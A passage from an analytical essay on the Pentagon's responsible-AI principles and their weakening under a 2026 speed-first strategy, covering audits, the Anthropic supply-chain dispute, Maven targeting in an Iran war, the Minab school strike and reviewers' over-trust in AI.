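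Patel replied at the end of 2020 that people across the department had to understand the principles before it issued policy, "at least if we want it to be meaningful and impactful." She wanted central direction that left the services free to decide how to follow it. Her argument was reasonable less than a year after Esper adopted the principles, but it became less convincing as the years passed and the department still had not issued the policy.

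### The missing rules

Auditors kept finding the same gap after Groen left. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timeline for writing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own. HSToday noted that some offices had made informal resources, which GAO did not count as policy. The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but by May 2025 it had only partly met one. The other three asked each military department to write its own guidance once the department-wide guidance existed, so the Pentagon's delay held those up too.

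The inspector general's evaluation of November 2024 found much the same in general AI policy. Hicks had wanted a directive setting out the CDAO's role by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the amount of coordination required. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the JAIC or to one of the three other offices that had merged into the CDAO, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about which of them was responsible for it.

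John Turner, the CDAO's acting policy deputy, replied that the office already had guidance for carrying out its AI strategy and was following it. He conceded that the inspector general had made "a credible claim" that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed the department's divided structure.

The Pentagon also made progress, and GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations it made in 2022, including one on common terminology. GAO closed another of the six after the Pentagon replaced the Joint Common Foundation, where Patel had hoped to put her checkpoints, with other tools. The recommendation on who is responsible for what is still open. The CDAO got its charter in November 2024, but a fuller directive on roles was still unpublished as of August 2025. In June 2026 the DoW Inspector General announced its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*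 (2026), which covers the recommendations still open from 2024.

These reviews covered strategies, inventories and policy, and were not meant to test whether any particular system met the five principles. A missing directive makes biased or unreliable software harder to catch, but it does not show that the Pentagon fielded any. It also makes the *responsible* principle harder to apply, because that principle depends on knowing who answers for a system.

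### Too vague, or too convenient?

Suppliers soon found the principles vague, a problem a reporter had raised with Shanahan in February 2020. Jared Dunnmon worked at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology quickly, and led the writing of its AI guidelines. He recalled at the Brookings event that companies welcomed the principles and then asked, "what does this mean I actually have to do?"

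The guidelines list questions for each stage of a project. Before anyone builds the drone software, the team has to define the task, choose a measure of success and find out how well people already do the job. The last step matters because, as Dunnmon pointed out, a mediocre system can be valuable if the current method is terrible. Software that finds 70% of vehicles in haze is better than analysts who find 50% but worse than analysts who find 90%. The team also checks who owns the data and where it came from, names the person responsible for the mission, estimates possible harms and plans how to go back to an earlier version.

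During development, the team guards the data against tampering, decides who may approve changes and prepares for outside audits. After deployment, it keeps checking the data, the harms and the system's performance.

This is much more specific than "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it makes neglect easier to spot, such as when a team has no named mission owner. But asking whether a team has estimated the harms does not settle how much harm is too much. Dunnmon also said that the DIU was not setting policy and meant the guidelines for its own programs. The DIU had leverage over those programs because it chose the suppliers and could write the memo that cleared a successful prototype for wider purchase, but an Army program elsewhere could ignore the worksheets.

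*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes a different remedy, aligning much of the Pentagon's vocabulary with that of NIST, the federal standards institute. "Equitable" would become "managing bias" and "governable" would become "safe", while "responsible" and "traceable" would stay. The Pentagon would also add "robustness", which the Defense Innovation Board had proposed and Esper's text left out. Shared terms would make it easier to compare systems and borrow civilian test methods, but "safe" needs a threshold as much as "governable" does.

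Heather Roff, the main author of the Board's principles, was pleased with the DIU's work and said it put "more meat on that bone". She worried more about incentives, because an office that exists to deliver prototypes quickly may "deploy, deploy, deploy" without asking whether the military can train enough people or whether the new tool works with older ones. Purchases that each look sensible can together make the force worse at fighting. She also said the Pentagon lacked good data on how people fail when they work with such systems, which is a problem for any estimate of harm. Dunnmon called the guidelines "our best working hypothesis".

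A more hostile critic could say that the Pentagon is deliberately vague, publishing ethical language to win over engineers, allies and voters and then building what it would have built anyway. The September 2022 fact sheet lends this some support, since its reasons for pursuing Responsible AI include "soft power" and earning the trust of the public and industry. Gibson also said openly that the British approach had to be "designed to enable not constrain".

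Patel's partial answer was that many of the principles are "rooted in sound engineering practices". Checking where training footage came from is useful even if the officials who ordered it mainly wanted good publicity. Shanahan had hoped that principles would reassure companies like Google, and real checks can make a program reassuring. The suspicion would be much weaker if the Pentagon could point to systems it had changed or refused because of the principles.

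### Changes in real programs

In the clearest named case, Patel's team tried its model card on Project Salus, which gave at least one working project a record that an auditor could read. The JAIC did not report that the card revealed a fault or led anyone to change the software.

The test harness probably changed more. Pinelis said in August 2020 that a supplier could submit a model, see the results and quickly improve it. For the logistics projects, this let the JAIC choose software based on measured performance. But the JAIC had bought the harness before Groen arrived, and a careful buyer would want one even without ethical principles. In its description of the harness, the center mentions no rejected models. Groen's argument also depends on units using the tested software more, and the center gives no figures on that.

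The DIU's guidelines went furthest beyond the JAIC. Dunnmon said in January 2022 that his office had used them on a number of programs over the previous 12 to 18 months and had published case studies. Teams on those programs had to think about harms and how to undo mistakes before they built anything, which could easily change a design. To know how often it did, an outsider would have to compare plans from before and after, or look at what the DIU turned down.

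The inspector general originally planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI products, as part of an evaluation that ended in 2024. The evaluators dropped that part when they saw that the basic policy was unfinished, and said they would consider it for a future evaluation.

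## The opposing view that speed matters more

Groen expected testing to persuade commanders to use AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary since January 2025, wants them to use it quickly and improve it as they go. He set out this policy on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, whose title uses the Pentagon's secondary name. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system does what people intend, but Hegseth did not define the term.

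### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and has started seven "pace-setting projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single leader who must show progress every month, and the first users were to demonstrate the results within six months.

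Several of Hegseth's orders affect testing. The military must get the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a model. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

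He left testing in place. He asked the CDAO for criteria for "robust experimentation" and wants feedback from operators within days. But the measures he named (deployment speed, usage and mission impact) are mostly about pace and uptake, and future funding is to depend mainly on the last two. Error rates are not on the list, though "mission impact" might include them. A program manager whose budget depends on usage has little reason to report the conditions in which the software fails, such as darkness.

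The memo also addresses some of Groen's complaints. In 2021 he worried that data was not visible across the department. The memo gives an office that refuses the CDAO's request for data seven days to justify the refusal. By September 2025, Groen was also calling for rapid implementation.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's first reason is competition. He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", without naming a rival. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

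This reason is strongest for software that ages quickly. Using the arithmetic from the two-tool example, if a model stays current for only three months, a month of testing has to raise use by half to make up for the delay, while a week of testing has to raise it by only about 9%. The 30-day rule is therefore a good argument only against slow testing, since the Pentagon could fit in tests that take days before the deadline.

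Hegseth also expects the forces to learn from use. Jane Pinelis had warned that tests leave a lot uncovered, and soldiers in the field will find failures that nobody thought to test for. Learning from use works well when users can see the mistakes. A staff officer notices a bad paragraph in a draft, but a commander hundreds of miles from a strike may not find out for months that the database entry for the building was wrong.

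The last reason is that existing law already limits what the military may do. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, and the law of war applies regardless of the Pentagon's AI policy. Congress has also added rules in the defense act for fiscal 2026, where LawAI lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. But the Defense Innovation Board meant its principles for questions that the law might miss, so the law cannot simply replace them. The law also does little about honest mistakes, since a commander who intends to obey it may still kill children in a school he believes is a barracks.

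### The principles since January 2026

Hegseth did not rescind or replace the five ethical principles, and his memo does not mention them. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the Pentagon implements them, and it treated the guidance from 2020 to 2022 as current. The principles appear to remain in place as of December 2026. But they rest on a secretary's memo, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive requirements that derive from them.

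Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he used the phrase for models without ideological "tuning" and without supplier rules that might limit lawful military uses. He ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the memo. That order could change the guidance under the principles without changing the principles themselves.

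The two meanings overlap less than they might seem to. The *equitable* principle is about unintended bias, such as the farm-truck errors, whereas Hegseth was concerned about political bias in a model's answers. The Pentagon followed up on that concern in October, when its contracting policy chief sent buyers a memo on the president's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

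The offices that oversee the principles have lost standing and staff. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under Michael's research and engineering office, so it no longer answers directly to the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, saw this as a promotion for AI and said it sent "strong signals to the department" that the technology was a priority, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He may well be right, but the office in charge of Responsible AI now reports to one of the main advocates of speed, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

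Hegseth had already ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent operational testing office, which oversees trials of major weapons in realistic conditions. His May 2025 order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders can check them.

Some of the decline began before Hegseth's policy. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That lapse began before Hegseth took office. The CDAO's Responsible AI division received permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

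GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the six tenets in Hicks's memo, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained why teams could fall short without breaking a rule: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February, and some were at an early stage.

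### Who sets the limits

Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language stops suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael still wants companies to protect their models from misuse. But Michael will not let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software may support.

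The AI company Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms allowing "all lawful uses". It refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

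Michael's argument was partly about reliability. In a memo that the court later summarized, he wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

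An army can reasonably want weapons that do not depend on a supplier's approval, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its forces fight. But Michael's worry is also a reason to doubt the 30-day rule. The court's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot simply keep an old one. If so, frequent updates make the Pentagon more dependent on its suppliers, and a short deadline gives it less time to check what they changed.

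On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In August a California judge had struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Both rulings stand for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse thought it likely that the court would agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

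Jack Shanahan had hoped that ethical principles would reassure companies like Google, but the dispute seems to have worried at least part of the industry. A technology trade association expressed concern on the day of the appeals ruling (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. But not all suppliers have left. Google, which once withdrew from Project Maven, supplied the first model for the Pentagon's own chatbot service.

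### Use without much testing

That service, GenAI.mil, is the most obvious evidence against Groen's claim that people will not use AI they do not trust. It opened in December 2025. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Michael said it grew from 80,000 users that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. This growth did not first require the kind of long trial program that Groen's center wanted for combat systems.

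The figure doesn't show how often people use the service, or for what. Michael's own example, reported by Fortune (2026), was a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Someone can read and correct such a draft before it goes out, so the writer needs little trust in the software. Many of the users had also probably tried similar chatbots at home. GenAI.mil shows that the Pentagon can spread AI quickly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Neither is true of the drone software in the earlier examples, because an analyst may have only seconds to check the software's output and cannot recall a missile.

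The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is a better test of combat tools. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, CDAO chief Cameron Stanley said that in the war with Iran the system also picked the units best placed to strike a target and suggested how they should attack.

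US forces relied on Maven heavily despite unimpressive test figures. Air Force Times reports that it identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, so Maven may have improved since, and they measure object recognition, not strike planning. Still, if commanders needed good test results before using AI, they would probably have been more reluctant to use Maven.

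A defender of Groen could reply that the Pentagon started Maven in 2017, so its users had years to learn what it could do. Their trust would then come from experience rather than formal tests. That fits Groen's later emphasis on "getting reps and sets" better than his 2021 argument, and it also fits Hegseth's view that people learn from use. Groen's original claim may still hold for a new tool. For a familiar one, testing seems more important for judging whether commanders should use it than for getting them to use it.

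### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month.

This pace leaves less time to check each target. For example, if 100 analysts each work 12 hours a day, they have 1,200 hours in total. That allows 12 hours for each of 100 targets, but only 72 minutes for each of 1,000. Planners can avoid this by preparing targets long before a war, but the intelligence may go out of date before it is used.

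The Associated Press (2026) found that at least one US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first morning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 people killed, including scores of children, while a United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its own investigation by late November.

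Information about what went wrong comes mainly from press reports. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* account in which investigators provisionally found the United States responsible. The school's building had once been part of a military base, and the planners used old intelligence that still showed it as part of the base. Satellite images suggest that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that an analyst wrote a note about the changes in 2019, but the planners never saw it because the systems did not share information.

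The role of AI is in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review listed three causes: reliance on Maven, the outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline mentions only the AI system. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. These accounts may be compatible, since software that works as designed will recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a naval facility.

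The Minab strike is weak evidence against the January strategy itself, because seven weeks was too short for the strategy to have changed much and the bad data was about a decade old. Hegseth's supporters could even say that the strike supports his orders on data sharing, which might have put the 2019 note in front of the planners. But the strike is stronger evidence against treating speed as the main measure of success, because a slower campaign would have given people more chances to ask for a comparison of recent satellite images with older ones. Semafor reported that the recent images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

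The gains from speed are also hard to establish, because a count of targets, like a count of users, measures activity rather than success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Those attacks do not show that slower strikes would have worked better, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the forces could have hit without AI.

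### Too much trust

Groen treated distrust as the problem to solve. Minab points to the opposite danger, that people approve what the software suggests because it is usually right. Groen left this danger out of his argument, although Pinelis's team had put it on its checklist.

In a made-up case, software proposes 1,000 targets and the reviewers check each one.

| Software | Wrong targets proposed | Share of mistakes reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
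|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right, wary reviewers | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 95% right, trusting reviewers | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 98% right, trusting reviewers | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The better software leads to three times as many wrong strikes as the worse one if its good record makes the reviewers careless. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, because the 98% version would score higher. Testers would have to evaluate the software and its reviewers together, for example by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many the reviewers catch under realistic time pressure.

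A reviewer with 72 minutes and a ten-year-old record may have little basis for rejecting a target, which weakens the common reassurance that a human made the final decision. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had done so at Minab, according to EconoTimes. If so, that matters for the *responsible* principle because a person can answer for the strike. The *traceable* principle would help more if it led the builders to show the age of the intelligence next to every proposed target.

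US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic comparison of old and new satellite images might well have detected the school's new walls. It would have been much less useful if it had relied on the planners' outdated database, or if the planners had stopped checking once it found no problem.
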